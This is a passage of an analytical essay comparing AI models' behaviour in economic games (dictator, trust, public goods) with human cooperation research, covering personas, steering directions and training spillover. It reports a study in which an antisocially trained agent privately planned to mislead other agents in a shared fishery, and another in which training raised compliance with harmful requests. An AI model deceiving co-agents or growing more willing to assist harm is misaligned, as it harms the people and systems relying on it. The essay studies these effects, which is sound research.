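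Some of this exaggeration comes from the design. One dictator decision is a noisy way to identify selfish people, and some of the women who gave little that day may be fairly generous in general. The word "selfish" in a model's prompt carries no such uncertainty. It would be fairer to tell the model only what a particular woman did, for example that she gave 3 units out of 50, and ask how she would play the trust game. The human groups are also small, at about 25 women each, so the true difference in returning could well be larger than 2 points.

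The chatbot results are also less precise than they look. Ou and colleagues collected at least 600 single-round games for each chatbot and persona, but each request asked for 30 games at once, so each combination had a little over 20 independent replies.

A persona also did not guarantee the same behaviour in similar games. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20% in the single-round game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game. In a third version, where a die roll after each round could end the game early, it sent 18%. The 66% is more than the selfish women sent, so someone who tested Claude only in the six-round game would have seen no sign of selfishness.

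### Agreeable agents and agreeable people

Personas can also be defined by scores instead of words such as "selfish". In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) gave 100 instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash random scores between 0 and 1 on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The instances moved around a two-dimensional space for 500 steps and played the prisoner's dilemma with others nearby. When the prompt included each instance's most recent encounter with its neighbours, the correlation between assigned agreeableness and the rate of cooperation was 0.55.

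The link is much weaker in people. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, had 340 people fill in personality questionnaires and play a dictator game, and found a correlation of 0.17 between agreeableness and giving. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of 51 traits and six economic games. The average correlations between individual traits and cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, so none came close to 0.55.

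Part of the gap is measurement error. An agent's agreeableness is exactly the number in its prompt, and its cooperation rate averages hundreds of decisions. A person's questionnaire score and single decision are both noisy. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie's agreeableness scale had a reliability of 0.91. For the game we can use 0.36, the correlation between people's cooperation in the 2014 study and their cooperation four months later. This gives

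$$\frac{0.17}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.36}} \approx 0.30$$

The correction is generous, because people's tendencies may really have changed in four months. Even after the correction, the human link is little more than half as strong as the simulated one.

The simulation could account for some of the remaining difference. Agreeable agents tended to gather in groups, where they met other cooperators and had more reason to keep cooperating. A small initial difference in cooperativeness could grow this way over 500 steps, but not in a single dictator decision. The prompt also asked each agent for a short reason that referred to its personality, which implies that personality should matter. In an example from the paper, a neurotic agent that defects explains, "Given my high neuroticism, I am anxious about being exploited." Gemini probably exaggerates the effect of agreeableness, but a proper test would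 have people and simulated players with the same questionnaire scores play the same game.

Gemini also connected neuroticism with less cooperation (−0.23). *Personality and prosocial behavior*, a smaller meta-analysis with almost the same title as the 2020 one, found no such link in 15 studies of people. Only agreeableness and openness were significantly related to prosocial behaviour, and both went with more of it. In an earlier human version of the moving-agents experiment, neurotic people tended to switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Gemini's neurotic agents kept their distance, as an anxious person plausibly might, but they switched slightly less than other agents.

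#### Kinds of niceness

In humans, giving also correlates differently with traits that a language model could easily lump together. Agreeableness has two parts, politeness (respecting others and not taking advantage of them) and compassion (caring how others feel). In Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie's study, giving in the dictator game had a correlation of 0.20 with politeness and 0.13 with compassion, and the link with compassion disappeared after the researchers controlled for politeness. Honesty-humility, a trait from another personality framework that covers fairness and lack of greed, had the strongest correlation, at 0.30. Patience and forgiveness, which that framework treats as a separate trait, had a correlation of 0.01.

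Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet explain such differences by arguing that a trait influences behaviour only if the situation lets people express it, for example by giving them a chance to exploit someone or to repay what someone did earlier. In the dictator game, fairness matters because the dictator can exploit a powerless partner, but forgiveness doesn't because the partner hasn't done anything yet. This would also explain why the same people aren't equally cooperative in every game. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016) likewise report that different traits predict different kinds of cooperative behaviour in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*.

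The 2017 study then made some participants bystanders to an unfair split. Half could pay to punish the dictator, and the other half could pay to compensate the victim. Compensating correlated at 0.27 with compassion and 0.11 with politeness. No trait clearly predicted punishing. But people who had given more as dictators also punished more, with a correlation of 0.32, whereas studies usually find that punishment is unrelated to giving. Perhaps both decisions reflected the same rule about splitting money equally, since the bystanders were judging the game they had just played.

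These details would make a demanding test for personas. A researcher could describe characters who are polite but cold, or compassionate but rude, and see whether the polite ones give more as dictators and the compassionate ones do more for victims. A model that only associates nice traits with nice behavior would make both kinds generous in every game. The experiments with selfish and agreeable personas can't detect this error because they vary one general kind of niceness at a time. They also leave out paying to punish, so they can't show whether punishment stays separate from cooperation across a model's characters.

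### Groups that match when individuals don't

A simulated population can behave like a human one overall even when its individual members do not behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a large human experiment in which each person played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tested nine open-weight models and selected Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human figure. In the chosen simulation, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

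The researchers picked the best of nine models by its average, so a good match on the average is not very surprising, and the behaviour of individuals is a more independent test. In a grid of 625 players, the share of rounds in which each player cooperated had a standard deviation of 0.170 among humans and 0.069 among Llama agents. Identical agents that each cooperated at random 29% of the time, the simulated average, would have a standard deviation of 0.064 over 50 rounds. The Llama agents may therefore have had almost none of the lasting differences in cooperativeness that make up a cooperative phenotype. In a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the agents' standard deviation was closer to the human one (0.148 against 0.158), possibly because the agents' positions differed.

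Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the people with imaginary players who flip a weighted coin each round and cooperate as often as people do on average. The coin-flippers reproduced the distribution of individual cooperation rates better than Llama did in two conditions and worse in another. This comparison favours the coin-flippers because they were given the correct average.

The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently than people did. People's cooperation changed steadily with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round. The agents' cooperation often changed more sharply with that share, and agents in the grid that had defected reacted in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved some of the matches with human behaviour but did not correct these reactions.

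Giving the agents simple personas, by telling them they were students or assigning them a gender, barely changed the results. This is hardly a fair test of personas in general, because knowing that someone is a student doesn't help much to predict how cooperative they are.

#### Descriptions taken from behaviour

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for more informative descriptions. A language model read records of people's earlier games and scored each person from 0 to 10 on features such as how well they understood the rules. A second model then received the scores and the evidence for them, and simulated new games under different rules. The researchers compared the results with those of new human players.

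In public goods games, the most useful feature was how sharply a person cuts their contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. Simulations given this feature scored 65.5 on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as a second group of people would come. Simulations with no description scored −1.0, and the best of three general-purpose persona collections scored 18.6. Adding all the other features made no clear difference. The most useful feature therefore describes how people react to others, which a single score for generosity would leave out.

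The profiles were much less useful when the researchers moved them between types of game. One set came from a game in which two players each request a number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, with a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. The best feature in that game was sensitivity to payoffs, but in public goods games it produced a score of −68.0, far worse than using no description. A profile from public goods games did improve the simulation of number requests.

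The uneven results count against the idea that a profile captures a person's general character, because we would expect such a profile to help in many settings, or at least to do no harm. However, requesting numbers tests strategic thinking more than cooperation, so that task provides little evidence about a cooperation factor. Na and colleagues don't claim to have measured stable traits, and the best features changed when they used other models. They also simulated one group of people and compared the results with another group, so the study can't show whether a profile predicts what the same person will do in a second game.

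In the number game, profiles improved the group-level mix of requests when the researchers pooled games with similar bonus rules. Simulations without profiles did better when the researchers scored each request against human choices under the same payoffs, because the profiles had produced a realistic variety of requests, but under the wrong payoffs.

### Simulated copies of real people

The most direct approach is to build each persona from one real person and compare the two. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, answered long surveys and played economic games for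 real money. Opus 5.5 then imitated each person, using either basic demographic facts or the full interview and survey answers. Participants repeated the survey questions and games two weeks later to show how well their first responses predicted their second.

Richer descriptions made the simulations much better at predicting attitudes. On a general survey of social and political views, the simulations gave the same answer as the person 60.4% of the time with demographic facts alone and 72.8% with the interview and surveys. People agreed with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The extra information did not improve predictions in the games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, while people's second decisions differed from their first by 0.21.

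Two hours of conversation about someone's life thus barely helped the model predict how much they would share. This may be partly because interviews and games measure different things. Even in people, behavior in the games is only weakly related to how friends and relatives describe them. But people were also more consistent with themselves than the simulations were with them, so the simulations missed some behavior that was predictable.

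The simulations may have ranked people correctly despite their average error. If every simulated player gave 20 points less than the real person, the error would be considerable, but the most generous people would still have the most generous simulations. The simulations do seem biased in this direction, because they chose options closer to the selfish, money-maximising ones than people did, and richer descriptions didn't correct this. Ruling out good ranking would require the correlation between people's decisions and those of their simulations.

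A 2026 study by Binz and others, cited by Na and colleagues, also suggests that describing a person adds little. Across a broad collection of behavioural experiments, adding participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers to the prompt hardly improved predictions of their individual responses.

#### Correlations between games

The five decisions in Park and colleagues' study were giving in the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, contributing to a public good and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. These include all four cooperation decisions from the 2014 study. Researchers could therefore calculate the ten correlations between pairs of decisions, for the 1,052 people and for their simulations, and compare the two sets. With this many participants, a correlation of 0.25 would be accurate to within about 0.06. It is not established whether anyone has made such a comparison,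 with these data or others.

The result is hard to predict. In Park and colleagues' surveys, simulations built from demographic facts exaggerated the correlations between answers and made people's attitudes look closer to one-dimensional than they are. Fuller descriptions removed about 60% of both distortions. If games work like survey answers, the simulated correlations should be too high. But the tendency towards selfish choices could lower them, because if nearly every simulated player kept the money, there would be little variation to correlate.

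The simulated people could show exactly the human correlations between games even if the generous simulations belonged to people who were not especially generous. The model would then have learned how decisions go together in a typical population without learning anything about these individuals. One way to check is to correlate each simulation's giving as a dictator with the real person's contribution to the public good. A simulation that had captured someone's general cooperativeness should predict their behaviour in both games.

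Park and colleagues' games don't include punishment. Even a perfect match on all ten correlations would therefore leave the separate punishment factor untested.

### Useful simulation and the model's own disposition

For simulation, it does not matter why the model reproduces human correlations, provided that it does so reliably. The correlations themselves can matter a lot. Suppose 30% of households in a town would refuse to contribute to a new park and 30% would refuse to contribute to a new library. With a correlation of $r$ between the two decisions, the share refusing both is

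$$0.3^2 + r \times 0.3 \times 0.7$$

If the decisions are unrelated, 9% of households contribute to neither. The share rises to about 14% with a correlation of 0.25, like that between people's choices in different games, and to about 22% with a correlation of 0.6. A simulation could therefore get both averages right and still overstate the number of complete free-riders by half because its characters are too consistent. Anyone using simulated people to plan a policy or try out an experiment has good reason to check the correlations, and a model that reproduced them would be useful even if it had no disposition of its own.

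However, a successful simulation is poor evidence about such a disposition. A good novelist can write a miser and a saint who each behave consistently from chapter to chapter, which shows that the novelist understands people but not whether the novelist is generous. On the imitation reading, a model can likewise predict what a selfish character would do in each game separately, which would be enough to produce a correlation across personas.

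One objection is that a model may have no self behind its characters. Phelps and Russell argue that GPT-3.5 has no intrinsic character, only a range of characters that prompts can call up, and that the familiar helpful assistant is usually one of these, set up by text the user doesn't see. If so, it makes little sense to ask what disposition lies behind the personas. But most users meet the assistant, and there are facts about how it behaves whatever the other characters do. Developers also train models to behave like this assistant, which makes it a better candidate than the others for the model's default.

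Instances without a persona also behave differently from those assigned one. Hishiki and colleagues' agents mostly kept cooperating without personality scores, even when the prompt included several past encounters. When the agents were given scores, which were average overall, cooperation fell to 8% at the longest memory. Gemini evidently plays ordinary people as much less cooperative in this game than it is without an assigned personality, so simulated people are a bad guide even to the model's average behaviour.

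Personas could still tell us about the default if all of a model's characters, including the assistant, draw on one general notion of generosity, because the default's choices should then fit the same pattern as the personas' choices. In Phelps and Russell's results, the four groups with assigned personas fall almost exactly on a straight line when their prisoner's dilemma scores are plotted against their dictator game scores, with a correlation of 0.99. The control group, which had no assigned persona, cooperated at 0.56 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it should score about 0.29 as a dictator according to that line, but it scored 0.18. Four groups are weak evidence for a line, however, and the dictator prompt said that the object was to earn money for oneself, which may have influenced players without a persona more than the others.

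## Experiments that alter the model itself

When models that give more in one game also give more in another, the reason could be size, release date or a shared reaction to the prompt. Changing one thing inside a single model avoids this problem, because the rest of the model, its developer and the prompt stay the same.

Interventions can also distinguish causes from effects. The correlation between giving and trusting is symmetric, but making a model more giving could increase its trust even if making it more trusting did not increase its giving.

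### A direction taken from the dictator game

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generous choices inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

The experiment started with two dictator game prompts that differ in one word: one calls the model a generous decision maker and the other a selfish one. The average gift, calculated from the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers, was 49.1% of the money with "generous", 22.1% with "selfish" and 46.4% with neither word.

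While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, which researchers call its activations. If $h(x)$ is this list at the end of prompt $x$, the effect of changing the word is

$$\delta = h(x_{\text{generous}}) - h(x_{\text{selfish}})$$

The individual numbers in $\delta$ are hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "split". Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and the product $\delta \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly changing the word moves the activations in that direction.

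The researchers repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the amount of money or used synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the features that ranked highly and moved in the same direction every time, then selected the top 2,048, about 0.024% of the total.

Next they used activation patching to test whether these features affect giving. They ran the model on the selfish prompt while overwriting the selected features with their values from the generous prompt, and also did the reverse. Each change moved giving towards its level under the other prompt. A subset of 655 features produced nearly the whole effect. Within it, the 328 features that were relatively active on multi-step reasoning problems had the largest effect. Overwriting them under the generous prompt cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same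 size from outside the subset. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so these 328 features account for a little over a third of the gap.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into a steering direction that works without the words "generous" and "selfish":

$$h' = h + \alpha f, \qquad f = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ between the two original prompts. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 adds that whole difference to the model's activations, and setting it to −1 subtracts it.

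Steering with this direction, which came only from the dictator game, also changed behavior in other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the games share something inside Llama, even though the unsteered model isn't equally generous in all of them. It gives away 46% in the dictator game, with no chance of getting anything back, but sends only 16% in the trust game, where people send about half.

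### Generosity, fairness or larger numbers

Steering also raised the minimum offer that Llama would accept in the ultimatum game. In people, this minimum correlates with punishment and is almost unrelated to giving. If the direction encoded only concern for the other player, steering should not make the model demand more for itself.

A preference for equal shares would explain both changes, since someone who wants an even split gives half and rejects offers well below half. Consistent with this, stronger positive steering moved dictator gifts towards an equal split, and some of the selected features promote words such as "split" and "equal". However, Llama gave only about half even when the prompt called it generous, so the original contrast contained no examples of larger gifts.

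A steering direction that simply made the model choose middling numbers over small ones would also produce these results. In each game the model replies with a single number, and steering raised that number every time, whether it was money for the other player or the minimum the model would accept for itself. Zhang and colleagues' feature labels don't rule this out, because their word list counts "zero", "low" and "minimal" as signs of self-interest and "50", "half" and "middle" as signs of fairness. The variations with \$20, \$70 and \$128 make a preference for the number 50 itself less likely, but not a preference for the middle of the range.

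The arithmetic puzzles are a weak check on this because they have correct answers. When a model gives one answer a high probability, steering may not change that answer even if it changes which numbers the model tends to favor. Choices about risk and patience, such as how much of \$100 to put into a risky asset, are a better check because they have no correct answer and affect nobody else. Zhang and colleagues also ran these, but they plot the results without discussing them.

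The three explanations make different predictions:

| What the direction encodes | Minimum acceptable offer, positive steering | Dictator gift when the partner receives four times the amount, positive steering | Amount the dictator keeps, if the prompt asks for that instead, negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | No higher | Above \$20 | Near \$100 |
| Equal outcomes | Towards \$50 | Towards \$20 | Near \$100 |
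| Middling over small numbers | Towards \$50 | Towards \$50 | Near \$0 |

The \$20 in the middle column comes from setting the partner's earnings equal to the dictator's, $4x = 100 - x$. Zhang and colleagues ran this version of the game, and giving rose with positive steering, but the comparison depends on the amount at which giving settled. All their prompts asked how much to give, so the last column is untested.

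### A direction taken from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoided most of the problem with numbers by deriving their altruism direction from ordinary text. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, and 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers as the altruism direction.

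Adding this direction raised the average dictator gift from \$15 to \$55 out of \$100. It also increased offers in the ultimatum game, compensation to a player the model had harmed, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The dilemmas contain no payoff tables, so a habit of answering game prompts with larger numbers is unlikely to explain these results. The \$55 gift is slightly more than an equal split, which fits generosity a little better than fairness.

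Mild negative steering made Qwen slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering increased its gifts and offers. The first effect may be small partly because Qwen already gives little, so its giving has less room to fall than Llama's, but that doesn't explain why giving rose. Very strong steering also makes the model's text less coherent, so some of the increase could be noise.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions inside the model. If so, even one model would need two separate adjustments to cover the range from selfish to generous, whereas the human cooperation factor is a single dimension covering that range.

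They did not test the altruism direction on punishment, but they did build a separate direction for forgiveness. One of the games for it lets the model punish a player who has taken more than their share, by paying \$5 to take \$15 from them. As the steering became stronger, another language model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. The same happened in a trust game with a partner who had kept everything before. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence, then sent only about \$30. Studies that rate what a model writes can therefore get the direction of a change wrong.

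Sun and Zhang also found a direction for expecting altruism from others, partly separate from the altruism direction. Steering with it changed the model's predictions about its partner more than steering with the altruism direction did. The trust game mixes expectations about the other player with concern for them, but steering could in principle separate the two.

### Altered copies of a model as rows

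A factor analysis needs many rows of data, so steering one model along one direction cannot produce one. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, created the rows by pushing three models towards 24 traits, one trait at a time. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The traits included cooperation, punitiveness, agreeableness, narcissism and power-seeking.

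The researchers induced the traits in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, further training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded answers showing the trait. Not every method suited every model. They then measured all 24 traits in each altered version and called any change in the untargeted traits "spillover". Spillover averaged about a quarter of the size of the intended change.

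The factor analysis used 19 traits and between 73 and 89 altered versions of each model. The factors arise because interventions on one trait also changed others. If every intervention had changed only its own trait, each trait's column in the table would be high in a few rows of its own and flat elsewhere. The correlations between traits would then all be slightly negative (around −0.05), with no shared variation for a common factor to explain.

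Three factors appeared in all three models, with loading similarities of at least 0.92:

- The first combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence.
- The second had agreeableness (0.88) and caring about the user (0.83) at one end and punitiveness (−0.68) at the other.
- The third combined honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75).

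Cooperation and punitiveness are on different factors, as in people. This resemblance is limited because the method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so their independence isn't a finding here, though it was in the German experiments. The second factor also has punishment and kindness at opposite ends, unlike the human punishment factor. The third factor looks closer to the human results, since honesty-humility was also the trait that best predicted people's giving in the dictator game.

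The number of factors depends on mixing prompted and trained versions. When the analysis included only the versions further trained on examples of a trait (14 to 18 per model), the data supported just one or two factors. The method of inducing a trait also affects which other traits change. Spillover from training on examples correlated at 0.71 with spillover from the same training in the other models, but at only 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning in the same model. If each trait had a fixed set of connections inside the model, the method should matter less.

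Many effects were also asymmetric. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training for narcissism barely changed honesty-humility (−0.08). If a single cause were behind both traits, training either one would normally change the other.

### Side effects of training for cooperation

Hunter and colleagues also tested whether correlations between human traits predict spillover. They had Claude Opus 5.5 turn published findings about human personality into a prediction for every pair of traits. These predictions correlated at 0.32 with the spillover from training on examples. That is better than chance, but Claude did about as well (0.35) without any theory to follow, and predicting each trait's average change across the other training runs did better (0.58). Much of what training changes in a model evidently has little to do with the intended trait.

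For cooperation, the predictions based on people were worse than useless, with a correlation of −0.44. These are the average changes across the three models, in standard deviations on an adjusted version of the rating scale:

| Trait | Predicted from people | Change after training for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Down | +0.84 |
| Punitiveness | Down | +0.62 |
| Agreeableness | Up | −0.52 |
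| Caring about the user | Up | −0.52 |

Training a model to cooperate could therefore make it harsher and more willing to help with harm, even if the goal was to make it kinder. The rise in punitiveness doesn't contradict the factor analysis, because a cooperation-trained copy is only one of dozens of rows in the data.

Some of these changes may have little to do with cooperation. In Qwen3.5-9B, training for other traits lowered caring about the user by 0.99 on average and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Training on neutral examples also lowered caring, by 0.34, and raised compliance, by 0.15. The researchers found that this general drift moves the model back towards its state before assistant training, so further training of almost any kind may reduce some of its care and caution. They trained each version only once, and a second run might give different numbers.

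It is also unclear whether these traits are the ones measured in the human experiments. The models didn't play games or have to give anything up. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, rated their written answers from 0 to 100. The researchers had earlier called the punitiveness measure "harm-elaboration", which suggests it is closer to spelling out harm than to giving up money to punish a free-rider. If so, it isn't surprising that it rose along with compliance with harmful requests. In Sun and Zhang's forgiveness experiment, the ratings and the choices moved in opposite directions, which is another reason for caution.

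Hunter and colleagues tested directions inside a model only with an earlier set of traits and an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They measured how each of 24 training runs had shifted the model's activations. Every pair of shifts pointed partly the same way, even when the traits were supposedly opposite. After they removed the part common to all runs, the shifts for opposite traits were still no more opposed than those for random pairs. This agrees with Sun and Zhang's suggestion that selfishness is not simply altruism in reverse.

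### Training on descriptions of other people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) measured models' choices in games after training them on thousands of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. In one set of documents, users mostly want to help others, and in another they mostly want to exploit others. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on the two sets. The documents described the users' motives but did not instruct the model to be kind or unkind.

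The model then played the trust game with \$10. Some prompts included a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had returned a lot (generous) or very little (exploitative). In other versions, a random device with the same record decided how much came back. These are the average amounts sent:

| Partner's record | Who decides the return | Prosocial documents | Antisocial documents |
|---|---|---|---|
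| Generous | A person | \$8.60 | \$7.30 |
| Generous | A random device | \$8.90 | \$9.00 |
| Exploitative | A person | \$4.30 | \$0.08 |
| Exploitative | A random device | \$5.40 | \$7.20 |

The copy trained on antisocial documents sent almost nothing to a person with an exploitative record but most of its money to a device with the same record. The training had therefore changed its trust in people, rather than simply making it less willing to part with money. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a second model trained in the same way, the antisocial copy also sent more to the device than to the person (\$3.50 against \$1.50), but the prosocial copy sent the device even more (\$6.50).

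Expectations are only part of the explanation, because the prosocial copy also gave more to an AI user even when that user could give nothing back. This result is uncertain because the amount the antisocial copies gave varied considerably between training runs.

The training also affected how agents behaved in a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to the original 100. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock never declines. Groups of five unaltered models lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. With one antisocial copy in the group, none of 15 runs lasted that long. The antisocial copy took 23 tons on average in the first month, and in every run its private notes included a plan to mislead the others.

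Training on prosocial documents did not have the opposite effect. Groups of five prosocial copies lasted 12 months in only six of 15 runs, a worse result than the unaltered model's. In the trust game, both the prosocial and the antisocial copies of Qwen sent more than the original when their partner had no record. Comparing only the two trained copies would hide these changes, which may come from training on synthetic documents of any kind.

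These experiments show that one change in training can affect trust, the use of a shared resource and possibly giving. They can't reveal a factor structure, because a single factor always fits two kinds of copies perfectly. None of the games let players pay to punish others.

### A common lever and a natural difference

A direction that changes giving in several games need not be what makes some models more generous than others. Alcohol, for example, both slows people's reactions and slurs their speech, but it doesn't explain why some sober people react more slowly than others.

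The distinction is easy to write down. Let $a_i$ be the natural position of unit $i$ along a direction, and let $b_k$ be how much one step along it changes behaviour in game $k$. The direction then contributes

$$b_j\, b_k\, \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

to the covariance between games $j$ and $k$. Steering experiments estimate the $b$ terms, while a factor across units also requires the units to differ in $a$.

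Zhang and colleagues measured their direction at the end of the prompt, before the first random draw. Separate instances that receive the same prompt have the same activations there, apart from rounding, so $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is zero. Changing the activations along this direction can therefore have a strong effect even though the correlation between instances is zero.

Kumar and colleagues found the reverse. The difference between their prosocial and antisocial copies lined up with a direction that runs from characters such as caregivers and altruists to characters such as saboteurs and spies. But steering along the combined persona direction changed the amount sent by at most 9 cents. The copies differed in $a$, but $b$ was close to zero, so this direction correlated with the difference between the copies but did not cause it.

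Researchers could test whether models naturally differ along a steering direction like Llama's by training many copies of Llama on different everyday material and measuring each copy's position along that direction. Copies of one model keep roughly comparable internal coordinates, but different models do not, so a direction from Llama has no meaning in Qwen. If copies further along the direction gave more in every game without punishing more, the direction would begin to resemble the human cooperative phenotype.

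It would still be unclear whether the steering directions reflect a disposition of the model or a character it can play. Zhang and colleagues, like Sun and Zhang, found their directions by instructing a model to be generous or selfish, so the directions capture what changes when the model takes on that role. Sun and Zhang's model also began to talk like a different character when steered. With negative steering, it used the word "utility" about 1.5 times per answer in the dictator game, compared with 0.2 times without steering. With positive steering, it used "kind" about once per answer, a word it otherwise almost never used.

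If a model learned a separate answer for each game, a direction from one game, or from moral dilemmas, should not carry over so easily to others. The transfer therefore counts against this simplest version of the imitation reading. But the answers could still be connected by a general idea of a generous person that the model learned from human text. The assistant might use the same idea when nobody assigns it a role, or its ordinary giving might have another source. Removing the direction from Llama's activations under the neutral prompt, without pushing towards selfishness, would help to decide between these possibilities. If Llama still gave away about 46%, its ordinary generosity would not depend on the direction used for steering.
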